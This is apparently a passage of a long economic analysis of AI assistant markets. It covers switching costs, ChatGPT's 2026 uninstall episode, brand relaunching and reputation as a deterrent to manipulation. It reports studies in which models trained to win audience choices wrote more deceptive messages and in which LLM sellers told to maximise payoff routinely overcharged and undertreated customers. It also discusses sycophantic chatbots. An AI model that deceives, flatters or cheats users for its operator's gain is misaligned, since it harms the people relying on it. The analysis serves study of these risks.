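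Active users see little difference in overall quality between the leading assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 active users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. Claude scored 3.80 out of 5 for satisfaction, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both scored 3.78. A user who switched between them would probably lose little, but might not expect to gain much either.

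Honesty is harder to judge in an assistant one has not used. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among those who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. People who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to start using it. But if the trust came from using it, an honest rival will struggle to attract people who have never tried it.

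Users' stated intentions suggest that they would react to a loss they could see. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25% ($5 a month on a $20 subscription). About 20% said they would switch to a competitor and 14% said they would give up AI tools, together more than the fifth assumed in the base case. Zou's respondents chose between hypothetical plans, and their choices implied that avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month to them. By the calculation above, that would justify moving costs of up to $323. But although more than 80% of the same respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

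People also put off switching when it would benefit them. Suppose switching takes $30 worth of effort, and the user gives anything that is not immediate only 90% of its usual weight. If she waits a month, she loses $2 now, but the effort then feels like only about $26.50, so waiting seems better than switching today. Next month she makes the same calculation and waits again. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) adds that people who expect to switch later don't look hard for the best offer at the start, so firms have little reason to compete for new customers either.

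### Courting new customers and exploiting captive ones

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) says a switching cost arises whenever a customer has made an investment in one seller that she would have to repeat with another. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys how firms respond to these costs. In its simplest model, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods and cannot promise future prices.

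Suppose two firms offer a service that costs $20 per period to provide, and a customer must pay $15 to switch between them. In the second period, her current firm can charge almost $35, because its rival cannot charge less than $20 without a loss and she would have to pay $15 to move. Both firms foresee this, so in the first period they compete for her until the price falls to $5. The low first price offsets the high second one, so over the two periods she pays $40, which is what it costs to serve her.

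Farrell and Klemperer think customers usually fare worse. A firm may spend its expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, and very low prices can attract people who leave as soon as the offer ends. A free assistant has little room for further discounts. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on American advertising in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and Anthropic about thirteen times as much. That spending may help people discover a useful product, but unlike a discount, it doesn't compensate them for later exploitation.

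Farrell and Klemperer also point out that firms can exploit captive customers through poor quality as well as high prices. Manipulation is a form of poor quality that contracts can hardly prevent. A maker can promise to keep a subscription at $20, but a customer would struggle to enforce a promise of impartial advice. A maker could also charge everyone the same price and still treat old and new users differently. It might give honest recommendations for the first six months, then slant them once the user had built up a long history with the product.

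A maker that has to treat present and new users alike must compromise between exploiting the first group and attracting the second. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which firms with many captive customers set higher prices because they have more to gain from those customers than from new ones. If the same holds for quality, a maker with a billion users has more reason to lower its quality than a small rival trying to grow.

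Lock-in does favour honesty in one way, because it tends to raise the profit a maker would lose if a user left. If it cut s from 20% to 5% but doubled m to $20, the threshold would be about $2.45, instead of the $1.23 it would be if m had stayed at $10. Klemperer reports that most theoretical models predict lock-in raises profits, though he found little convincing evidence from real markets. Arie and Grieco, in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, identify a further short-term effect that can push prices down.

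### What holds users of AI products

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer incurs only when she first learns to use a product, from transaction costs, which recur every time she switches. Many people have already learned to use a second assistant. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% had used at least two in the past six months. In Zou's sample, which was closer to the general population of users, four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks.

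People who use several assistants can stop using one of them for only some tasks. Someone who distrusts an assistant's shopping advice can take those questions elsewhere and keep using it for code. The maker then loses any commissions on that person's purchases, which is the right penalty for manipulative shopping advice, but it may lose nothing if the person pays a flat subscription instead.

Stored memory makes a complete move harder. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a user who switches loses an assistant tailored to her and has to teach the new one her preferences from scratch. *The Memory Wars* (2025) compares switching to a "cognitive amputation". Neither paper measures how many people stay for this reason. In late 2025, better long-term memory was the second most common request among the users Awan and colleagues surveyed, which suggests that their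 assistants did not yet remember enough to make leaving very hard.

Leaving an assistant should get harder as its memory improves, but rivals have a reason to make switching easier. By March 2026 Anthropic had released a feature for importing memories into Claude. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges that downloading one's personal data is cumbersome and that most people won't make the effort. For someone who mainly asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets, re-creating the useful part of an assistant's memory might take an evening, which is a real cost but probably less than $100.

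Links to other software may matter more, because a user can't recreate them by copying a file of memories. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* attributes part of Gemini's growth to its connections with Android, Google Search and Google's Workspace office software. A user who moves to an assistant without access to her email and calendar has to paste things in by hand every day. This makes the rival less useful for as long as she uses it, so it can keep her from leaving even if switching takes no time.

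Defaults work even on people who could easily leave. Zou found that Gemini's main users reported the lowest switching costs, yet were the least likely to rely on a second assistant. Starting with a product also seems to make people like it more. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who came to it later rated it 2.82. The later users may have preferred the assistant they had before, but Farrell and Klemperer mention psychological research in which choosing a product made people like it more.

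In offices, the person who notices manipulation often isn't the customer. In Zou's survey, an employer or school provided 72% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot. Employees can complain or use something else on their own phones, but they cannot cancel the plan. Their employers can switch more easily. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites purchasing data showing that, among organisations that buy generative AI, 84% used OpenAI and 56% used Anthropic. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 40% were already paying both companies. An office default therefore restricts employees much more than it restricts the employer, who may never see the slanted answers.

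Network effects, which keep people on social networks, seem weak for assistants. A product has a direct network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as others join, as a telephone does. It has an indirect one if a larger user base attracts useful additions, such as software for an operating system. An assistant does not give worse answers when a user's friends switch to another, so users can leave without coordinating. Shared workspaces and add-ons create some network effects, and an app such as Character.AI has stronger ones because its users create the characters. An assistant's memory, which *The Memory Wars* calls a new kind of network effect, is better understood as a switching cost, because it depends on the user's own past conversations and not on how many other people use the product.

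Attachment is probably the strongest tie, though it affects fewer people. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* observes that leaving is distressing when the stored history includes intimate disclosures and ways of coping. Moving the chat logs might not remove that distress, because the user may see the new companion as a stranger who has read her diary. Wu records that during the protests over GPT-4o's removal, some users asked institutions to recognise long-term relationships between people and AI. If leaving a companion would hurt someone as much as losing $500, its maker could exploit her for up to $10 a month before she had reason to leave.

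### When a product makes the alternatives seem worse

The main alternative to an AI companion may be a friend, so a companion that made friends seem less rewarding would be harder to leave, even if it had not improved. In the switching calculation, making the alternative seem worth $1 a month less has the same effect as adding $50 to the cost of switching.

The May 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some evidence that sycophantic AI can do this. In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem, named someone they would normally discuss it with, and then talked it over with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at about 0.2 and 0.3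 standard deviations.

In the three-week experiment, people who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on average. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the decline in satisfaction with social life. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people feel detectably less understood by others, so their friends apparently became less satisfying mainly in comparison with the chatbot.

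However, the participants did not spend less time with other people, and the experiment did not test whether they found the chatbot harder to give up. Three weeks may be too short for either effect to appear. A fall of 0.19 points in social satisfaction also makes anyone's alternatives to the chatbot only slightly worse. It would matter most to someone with few friends, although Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that people with weaker social networks were more strongly affected.

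### The ChatGPT uninstalls of February 2026

The best evidence that users can leave quickly comes from a dispute about military contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it lost its contract on 27 February 2026, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said it had the same safeguards, but calls to "Cancel ChatGPT" spread across social media. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users posted instructions for deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude.

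On Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. Nearly four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but they could still be a small share of ChatGPT's users. If one user in 2,000 had deleted the app on Friday, for example, about one in 500 would have done so on Saturday. Some of them may also have kept their accounts and continued to use the website.

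Lee's other figures for that weekend give a rough idea of the loss. The app had 2% fewer daily American users than in the previous week, and visits to the website fell 17%. If the 2% had all left for good and nobody followed them, s would be 0.02, and the threshold in the base case would fall to 49 cents. The fall in visits would put s close to its base-case value, but the same people may just have visited less often, and either fall may be partly a weekend effect. Worldwide, the number of people using ChatGPT rose 3% on the Monday.

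Claude's American downloads rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when it reached the top of Apple's download chart. A small share of ChatGPT's users could have produced this jump, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of them had moved to Claude, its audience would have grown by about 60%. Claude was also rising before the dispute, and had been in the top ten since Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked ChatGPT for introducing advertising.

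The surge in uninstalls lasted at least two weeks. Huang puts its peak in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about three times the app's average, and by June the rate had fallen closer to normal. Claude led in daily American downloads for only five days, from 1 to 5 March. Even that is uncertain, because another firm, Similarweb, estimated about 312,000 downloads for ChatGPT and 186,000 for Claude on 1 March, according to Digiday. After 5 March ChatGPT led every day, but by a much smaller margin than before, so the episode may have had a lasting effect on which assistant new users chose.

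### ChatGPT's share of the market

In the same month, ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). By the end of May it was 46.4%. The decline had begun long before the Pentagon agreement. Digiday reports that ChatGPT's worldwide share among the seven leading chatbot apps fell from 73% to 57% between August 2025 and February 2026. Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained share equal to most of that loss. Three weeks before the agreement, Fortune (2026) also reported that Grok was growing rapidly.

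The level of ChatGPT's share depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of apps and websites, worldwide, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Leading chatbot apps, United States, February 2026 | 42% | 25% | 4% |
| Main assistant of American users, June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% |

An assistant's share can fall without any users leaving. Digital Today reports the monthly users behind the first row as 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. These numbers match the percentages only if the total is about 2.4 billion, which suggests that someone who uses two assistants is counted twice. If 100 people used only ChatGPT and all of them started using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share would fall from 100% to 50% even though it had lost no users. ChatGPT was still growing, and its app passed a billion monthly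 users in May.

The growth of Gemini and Claude makes it easier for users to leave an AI assistant. More people are now familiar with a second one and can switch to it without learning anything new.

### Public acts and hidden ones

The February episode shows that s can rise quickly when a company does something in public that its users dislike. People learned of the agreement within hours and did not need to test the product to confirm it. A well-known rival had just refused similar work, so they had an obvious place to go. Many left even though the agreement had not harmed them personally, since it did not make ChatGPT's answers worse. For them, switching must have been easy enough that disapproval alone was enough reason to do it.

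Users steered to the wrong dishwasher have none of these advantages. They don't know anything has happened, and if they suspect it, they can't easily tell whether a rival would do the same. The episode is evidence of how people behave once p has reached one, but not that p is high for manipulation, or that users would be as angry about a slanted recommendation as about autonomous weapons. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, only five of 170 complaints about assistants concerned sycophancy, while 38 concerned invented facts.

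Users who moved to Anthropic may also have overlooked a less visible decision it had made. Digiday reports that in the week of the dispute, Anthropic dropped a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models if it could not guarantee their safety. This was not manipulation, and some users may have known about it and still preferred Anthropic. But the change was public, and it did not prevent Claude's rise.

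A better test of s would be a case where users learned that an assistant had slanted its answers for profit and could choose whether to stay. The closest case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, before most users had much reason to leave.

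## Short horizons, thin margins and brands that can be replaced

Losing users hurts the maker of a manipulative product only if the maker wanted to keep them. If m, the monthly profit on an honestly treated user, is $1 instead of $10 and the rest of the base case stays the same, the largest monthly gain from manipulation that reputation can outweigh falls from $4.90 to $0.49. A maker can also avoid part of the loss by starting again under a new name.

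### Users who bring in no profit

A free user who sees no advertisements uses computing power and pays nothing, so m is negative for her. The maker minds losing her only if it hopes to earn something from her later.

Suppose a user costs the maker $1 a month for two years and then brings in $5 a month, from a subscription or from honest advertising. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.98, her future business is worth about $132 today, and reputation deters manipulation worth up to $1.32 a month. With a δ of 0.90, the later income is worth less today than the early losses. Her future business is then worth about minus $5, and the maker would be better off losing her. The prospect of later revenue can therefore restrain a firm that is losing money on its users now, but only if the firm is patient.

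The source of later revenue also matters. A maker that plans to slant its recommendations once it has enough users has a reason to behave well until then. After that, the plan gives it no such reason, because m counts only profit earned honestly.

A company can have a lot to lose before it earns anything, because investors expect it to earn money later. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, or roughly $850 for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. If exposure cost the company a fifth of its value, and p were 5% as in the base case, reputation would deter any manipulation worth less than about $8.50 a month per user. The average probably overstates what a free user is worth, since much of the valuation must rest on business customers and products that don't exist yet.

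Character.AI is at the other extreme. The winning bid in its bankruptcy auction was about $1.60 for each of its roughly 20 million monthly users, and the same calculation gives a threshold of less than two cents a month. Bankrupt companies sell cheaply, and the user count is a rough estimate, but even at ten times the price, the company would have very little to lose per user from a damaged reputation.

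Sales to businesses could make up for some of this. Suppose a maker has one paid office account for every ten free users and earns $20 a month on each account, or $2 per free user. If exposure drove away a fifth of the accounts, the threshold would be 98 cents even if the free users were worth nothing. But an employer that pays for a version without advertising may not care what happens in the free one. If exposure drove away only 2% of the accounts, the threshold would be about ten cents.

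### When competition hurts honesty and when it helps

Firms need a price premium to have something to lose by cheating, and competition may remove that premium. Klein and Leffler thought it would survive because buyers would take a low price as a sign of poor quality. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, asks whether rational buyers would draw that conclusion.

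Suppose two firms each sell an assistant for $20 a month and make $10 a month on every user. One firm cuts its price to $12 for one month. Users have no reason to suspect it of manipulating them that month, because manipulation would earn the firm the same extra amount at either price, and it still expects to make $10 a month from them later. They accept the offer, the rival responds in kind, and neither firm can maintain the price that kept both honest. In Kranton's model, this happens when a price cut wins customers who stay. If the new customers would soon leave, the firm would be tempted to cheat them before they left. Buyers would foresee that and ignore the offer, so the higher price would survive. Kranton suggests that guilds and professional associations may have protected quality by restraining such price competition.

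AI makers compete partly by giving away better models, which directly lowers m, the profit on each user. Advertising campaigns weaken reputation's deterrent effect less, because they are a sunk cost and leave that profit unchanged.

*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) describes the opposite effect. A firm without rivals can become careless once users trust it, because a suspicious incident then lowers their trust only slightly, from 99% to 97.5% in the earlier example, and they have nowhere else to go. But if users have 99% trust in a rival with a clean record and can switch freely, every user does slightly better by switching, so s jumps to one.

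In the equilibrium that Hörner studies, only firms that have never disappointed a customer survive. Their prices start below cost and rise as their clean record lengthens, so they have more and more to lose. But this standard is so harsh that if an honest assistant had a 2% chance each month of accidentally producing a suspicious incident, only about 30% of honest makers would last five years.

The result also depends on users being able to switch products for free. Suppose manipulation costs a user $2 a month. A difference of 1.5 percentage points in trust is then worth about three cents a month to her, or roughly $1.50 in total, so she would switch only if doing so cost her less than that.

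Bar-Isaac (2004) argues in *Imperfect competition and commitment* that whether competition discourages cheating depends on whether it reduces a trusted firm's profits faster or slower than a disgraced firm's. In the model, one firm is tempted to cheat, its rivals are always honest, and buyers learn the truth at the end of each period. The table applies the model's formulas to an illustrative case in which the products are close substitutes, the dishonest version is 20% worse, and each period lasts almost three years, so a dollar due next period is worth 50 cents today.

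| Honest rivals | Profit per period if trusted | Profit per period once exposed | Gain from cheating once | Value today of the later losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $101 million | $80 million | $24 million | $21 million |
| Two | $28 million | $14 million | $13 million | $14 million |
| Ten | $3.3 million | $0 | $5.3 million | $3.3 million |

Honesty pays only when the firm has one to four rivals. The first few rivals hurt a firm exposed as manipulative more than a trusted one, because the exposed firm's customers can now switch. Once there are enough rivals that an exposed firm would earn nothing, any more reduce only a trusted firm's profit.

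In the deterrence condition, competition raises s and lowers m. If it doubles s from 20% to 40%, the threshold rises as long as m stays above $5. Competition has much less effect on p, and Hörner accepts that competition is unlikely to make a difference when customers are poorly informed.

Reputation seems likely to deter manipulation by general assistants, at least for paying users. According to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had about 84% of users in May 2026, and a $20 subscription leaves room for a profit margin. Reputation would be a weaker deterrent in a crowd of similar companion apps that all struggle to cover their computing bills.

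### What shortens a firm's horizon

The base value of δ, 0.98, suits a firm that expects to survive and whose managers care about its long-term profit. Many AI companies depend on outside funding, and that alone can lower δ considerably. If a maker has a 3% chance each month of running out of money, its effective δ is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95, and the threshold falls from $4.90 to $1.92.

A company in that position may need impressive figures to survive. Suppose investors will decide next month whether to keep funding it, and a month of manipulation would improve its user numbers enough to raise the chance that they do by two percentage points. Each user is worth $500 to the company if it survives, so the improved chance is worth $10 per user, about twice the largest gain that reputation can deter in the base case. The same manipulation might not be worth the risk to a company with ten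 years of cash.

A race for users has a similar effect. If people rarely switch assistants once they have settled on one, makers have to win them now, and the damage to their reputations comes later. OpenAI's October 2025 "Code Orange" memo set a year-end target for daily users.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to go public, with OpenAI seeking a valuation of up to $1 trillion (The Business Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic*, 2026). MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the listing will pressure the company to earn more from its new advertising business. Shareholders who watch quarterly revenue could well shorten OpenAI's horizon.

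A share price can also lengthen an executive's horizon, because it reflects profits that investors expect years from now. If investors learn of manipulation and think a fifth of users will leave, the share price falls that day, so even an executive who thinks only a few months ahead feels the loss. But this happens only after the manipulation is exposed. Until then, investors see the extra revenue and may not know where it came from.

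The staff who shape a product can be more impatient than its owners. Suppose a manager's bonus depends on total engagement over the next three months. In the base case, a month of manipulation leaves the product with 1% fewer users from then on. Over three months, that loss adds up to 3% of one month's engagement, so the manager gains from any tactic that raises engagement this month by more than 3%. The owners, who also care about all the later months, would need an increase of 49% to break even. The manager may manipulate users without intending to, by simply keeping whichever version of a goodbye message gives the best quarterly figures. Paying staff in shares they cannot sell for several years would bring their interests closer to the owners'.

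### Models trained to win the next choice

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, for the extreme case, in which only the next choice counts. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages the majority preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

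Each trained model then competed with its original self on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods. The table covers the version of the training that included people's reasons. The gain is the trained model's vote share minus 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in percentage points | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
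| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to be truthful. It rose most in Qwen's social media posts, while Llama's became more accurate. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

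The evidence on sales is weaker than the abstract suggests. El and Zou had GPT-4o judge the pitches three times, and two of those rounds gave exactly the same rate of deception for the trained Llama as for the original. They also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. With that audience, the increase in Llama's misleading pitches was clearer, from 2.44% to 3.58%, but election falsehoods did not rise on average.

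Most of Llama's gain in sales probably came from better writing. Misleading pitches became only 0.32 percentage points more common. Even if each additional misleading pitch won a sale that an honest one would have lost, they would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. A seller could have removed them and kept nearly all the extra sales, so a modest concern for reputation should make removing them worthwhile. By the same calculation, falsehoods could explain up to two fifths of the gain for Qwen's social media posts. A judge that looks for false statements would also miss subtler slants, such as leaving out a product's main drawback.

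Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitch, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But neither they nor the simulated audience received the product or dealt with the seller again. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. If the claim was wrong, a buyer might have noticed when the case arrived, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise invented claims. Their experiment therefore shows how a seller's messages can change when the seller has no reputation to lose, which corresponds to a δ of zero.

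### Reputations that a seller can abandon

A seller can also choose to abandon its reputation. Gatta and colleagues model a seller that builds up a good name, cheats its customers once and then starts again. They mainly apply the model to a software agent that takes on paid tasks over a blockchain, where it can operate without revealing who controls it.

In the model, reputation has a level, which is how good the ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. Both run from zero to one. A perfect score from three customers gives a high level but a low maturity. Demand rises with both and is zero if either is zero. In the numerical version, demand is the square root of the level times the maturity.

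Suppose the best possible reputation attracts $100,000 of business per period. An agent with a level of 0.81 and a maturity of 0.64 attracts $72,000. With the paper's baseline figures, it earns a 6% fee if it is honest, or $4,320 per period. If it cheats, it keeps 70% of the money in its care, or $50,400, once. It then pays $5,000 to restart with a new reputation that attracts only $1,000 of business. Suppose also that a dollar due next period is worth 90 cents today, and that reputations change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed. We also ignore the cost of effort.

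| Business the agent attracts | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $18,000 | $16,540 |
| $72,000 | $43,200 | $45,940 |

The smaller agent stays honest and the larger one cheats. The dividing line is about $44,600 of business. A better reputation makes an impatient agent like this one less trustworthy, because each extra dollar of business adds 60 cents to the value of future fees but 70 cents to the gain from betrayal. If a dollar due next period were worth 95 cents today, the future fees would be worth $1.20 per dollar of business, and agents of every size would stay honest.

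A seller that cheats and keeps its old name may lose little business. If the larger agent's level fell by a tenth while its record kept getting longer, its business would shrink by only about 4%. Gatta and colleagues therefore find that forcing a cheat to start again from nothing generally deters more than letting it carry on under the same name. Reputation is weaker when sellers can easily take new names, and also when customers overlook a betrayal because the seller has been around for years.

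A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can change the result. The larger agent would have to lock up $14,400 for a deposit of 20% of its business. If that costs it 3% per period, staying honest is still worth $38,880, while cheating is worth only about $31,500. But the deposit also makes honest business less profitable, and in the model an honest agent with a larger deposit puts less effort into its work, so the deposit should be just large enough to prevent cheating. These results are all theoretical, and the model's one-time theft is more dramatic than the steady, small-scale manipulation that an assistant might practise.

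### What a new name costs

A new name usually puts its owner at a disadvantage, even when registering it is free, because people distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, explain why using a game in which strangers meet at random online. Two players who cooperate earn a point each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns two, and the victim loses one. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone with a bad record, which can keep everyone cooperating. But if new names are free, a cheat can discard a bad record and return as a newcomer.

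The remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have built a record. A cheater who starts again under a new name then loses more than the cheating gained. Honest newcomers are treated just as badly, which is a waste, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation when there are many players and a few of them make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble. Entry fees would work but would keep out people who have little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick also propose a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community without revealing who they are.

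For an AI product, the dues are the free months, discounts and advertising that it takes to win users under an unknown name. Call this cost k per user. After exposure, the maker can keep its old name and lose a share s of its users, or relaunch and pay k. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so the deterrence condition becomes

g ≤ p × the smaller of k and s × m × δ/(1−δ).

In the base case, keeping the old name after exposure costs $98 per user. If building a new brand costs $20 per user, the maker relaunches instead, and the threshold falls from $4.90 to $1.00. The maker then no longer has to worry about losing a user's future business, so larger margins or angrier customers would not restrain it further.

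Running several brands at once also weakens the deterrent. Suppose a maker divides its users equally among five companion apps that nobody knows are related. If each user has the same small chance of exposing the manipulation, p for each app falls from 5% to about 1%. Even if the maker never relaunches, the threshold drops to about 98 cents, because each app is less likely to have a scandal, and a scandal affects only that app.

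A small companion app is well placed to relaunch under a new name. Few people know who owns it, and the owner can rent a model from another company and give the old characters new names and faces. A successful relaunch leaves little to connect the two names, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Users attached to a particular companion may not accept a replacement, but people who had never heard of the old app would see only a new one.

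A large laboratory cannot do the same. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o, but if it changed its company name, journalists would connect the new name with the old one on the first day, and its staff, data centres and business contracts would also identify it. For such a firm, k is too high to affect the threshold, which stays at $4.90. Reputation may still fail to deter it, because users who have relied on it for years might forgive a single scandal.

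A deposit could make relaunching less attractive to the small app. If its owner had to forfeit $20 per user when the app was exposed, the threshold would rise from $1.00 to $2.00. Per user, tying up that money at a δ of 0.98 costs 40 cents a month, which an app earning $10 a month could afford, but which would take two fifths of the profit of an app earning $1.

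## Whether reputation restrains AI sellers and AI buyers in experiments

In an experimental market, researchers can remove sellers' reputations by hiding which seller is which, then see how the sellers behave, a test they can't run on real companies. Recent studies have tried this and other arrangements with language models as the sellers, the buyers or both.

### The credence-goods game

Two of the studies use a game that Dulleck and colleagues ran with human players. A customer has a problem, such as a car fault, that is either big or small, and only the expert selling the repair can tell which. The expert can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment is a repair too small to solve the problem, overtreatment is a bigger repair than needed, and overcharging is billing for the big repair after doing the small one. The customer notices only undertreatment, because the car still doesn't run.

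A customer's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and solving it is worth $10 to the customer. The big repair costs the expert $6 and solves either problem, while the small one costs $2 and solves only the small problem. A selfish expert always does the small repair and bills for the big one. That repair has an even chance of solving the problem, so it is worth $5 to the customer on average. Since a customer who stays away keeps $1.60 and prices are in whole dollars, the customer should come only if the price is $3 or less.

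In the human experiment, overcharging fell from 88% of cases to 62% when customers could recognise sellers they had met before, perhaps because customers noticed who always billed for the big repair. Undertreatment stayed above 50%, even though customers reacted to it. In markets where they could not recognise sellers, customers could not avoid the one who had undertreated them, so many stopped trading with any seller. Only 32% traded again in the round after undertreatment, compared with 57% after an adequate repair.

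### AI experts and AI customers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both the expert sellers and their customers. Four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds, and they simulated 15 such markets for each set of conditions. In markets with reputation, experts kept their names from round to round, so each customer could remember how an expert had treated it. In markets without reputation, the names changed at random. Customers never saw how experts had treated other customers.

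Some experts had no stated objective. Others were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the two players' total payoff. The table shows how often customers who traded were cheated, first without reputation and then with it. The human figures come from the matching markets in the older experiment.

| Experts | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
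|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% → 64% | 8% → 10% | 79% → 62% |
| AI, no objective | 100% → 87% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 100% |
| AI, own payoff | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 99% → 95% |
| AI, fairness | 2% → 5% | 26% → 25% | 4% → 21% |
| AI, total payoff | 6% → 3% | 9% → 32% | 7% → 7% |

The instruction had a much larger effect than reputation. These rates depend on which experts the customers picked, so Erlei and Meub separately measured what all the experts planned to do. Among experts given no objective, reputation reduced planned undertreatment by about six percentage points and planned overcharging by about two. Among those told to maximise their own payoff, it reduced both by less than two points.

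Reputation increased planned overtreatment by about 22 points under the fairness instruction and 11 points under the total-payoff instruction. Overtreatment wastes $4 each time. It may protect an expert's good name, because an expert who always does the big repair never leaves a problem unsolved, but the study did not test that explanation. When customers could verify which repair they had received, reputation instead cut planned overtreatment by 29 points under the fairness instruction.

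With selfish experts, the four customers together earned $160 over the 16 rounds without reputation and $55 with it. Luck probably explains most of the difference. The published averages imply that about 69% of the customers who traded without reputation had the small problem, compared with about 48% of those who traded with it, even though customers did not know their problem when they decided to trade. With an even mix of problems, each customer would have earned about $1.24 a round without reputation and $1.05 with it.

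Both figures are below the $1.60 that customers could have had by not trading. At first almost none traded, but prices fell, and from the fourth round nearly all did. They chose experts with low prices and kept going back to ones who cheated them. In the deterrence condition, s was close to zero, even though switching cost nothing and the customers had a complete record of their own losses.

Reputation reduced overcharging by the human players, even though they, like the other players, knew which round would be the last. Theory predicts that reputation has little effect in that case, as in Selten's chain-store paradox.

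### People who deal with AI experts

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put human customers in the same game with experts played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Each game lasted one round, so experts could not build reputations. When no rule restrained the experts, 66% of people were willing to approach a human expert, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI one. Their caution was justified, because the AI, instructed to maximise its owner's payoff, always did the small repair and charged for the big one, whereas only about 30% of human experts planned to cheat any of their four customers.

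In a further experiment, human experts could let the AI act for them with an objective they chose. Most delegated, and their two most popular choices were to maximise their own payoff and to maximise the total payoff. Erlei then showed the chosen objective to some customers and hid it from others.

When customers could not see the AI experts' objectives, the experts with selfish instructions attracted 53% of them, probably because they charged less. When customers could see the objectives, that share fell to 11%, while the share going to AI experts that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. The share of people willing to use an expert rose from 66% to 80%, and customers' average earnings rose from $1.70 to $2.90.

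Telling customers an expert's objective did what a reputation is supposed to do, starting from the first meeting. Customers could rely on this disclosure because the experimenter made it. A company, however, can announce that its assistant puts users first whatever its private instructions are. The experiment suggests a motive for doing so, because experts earned the most when every AI was selfish and customers didn't know it.

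### Ratings backed by a deposit

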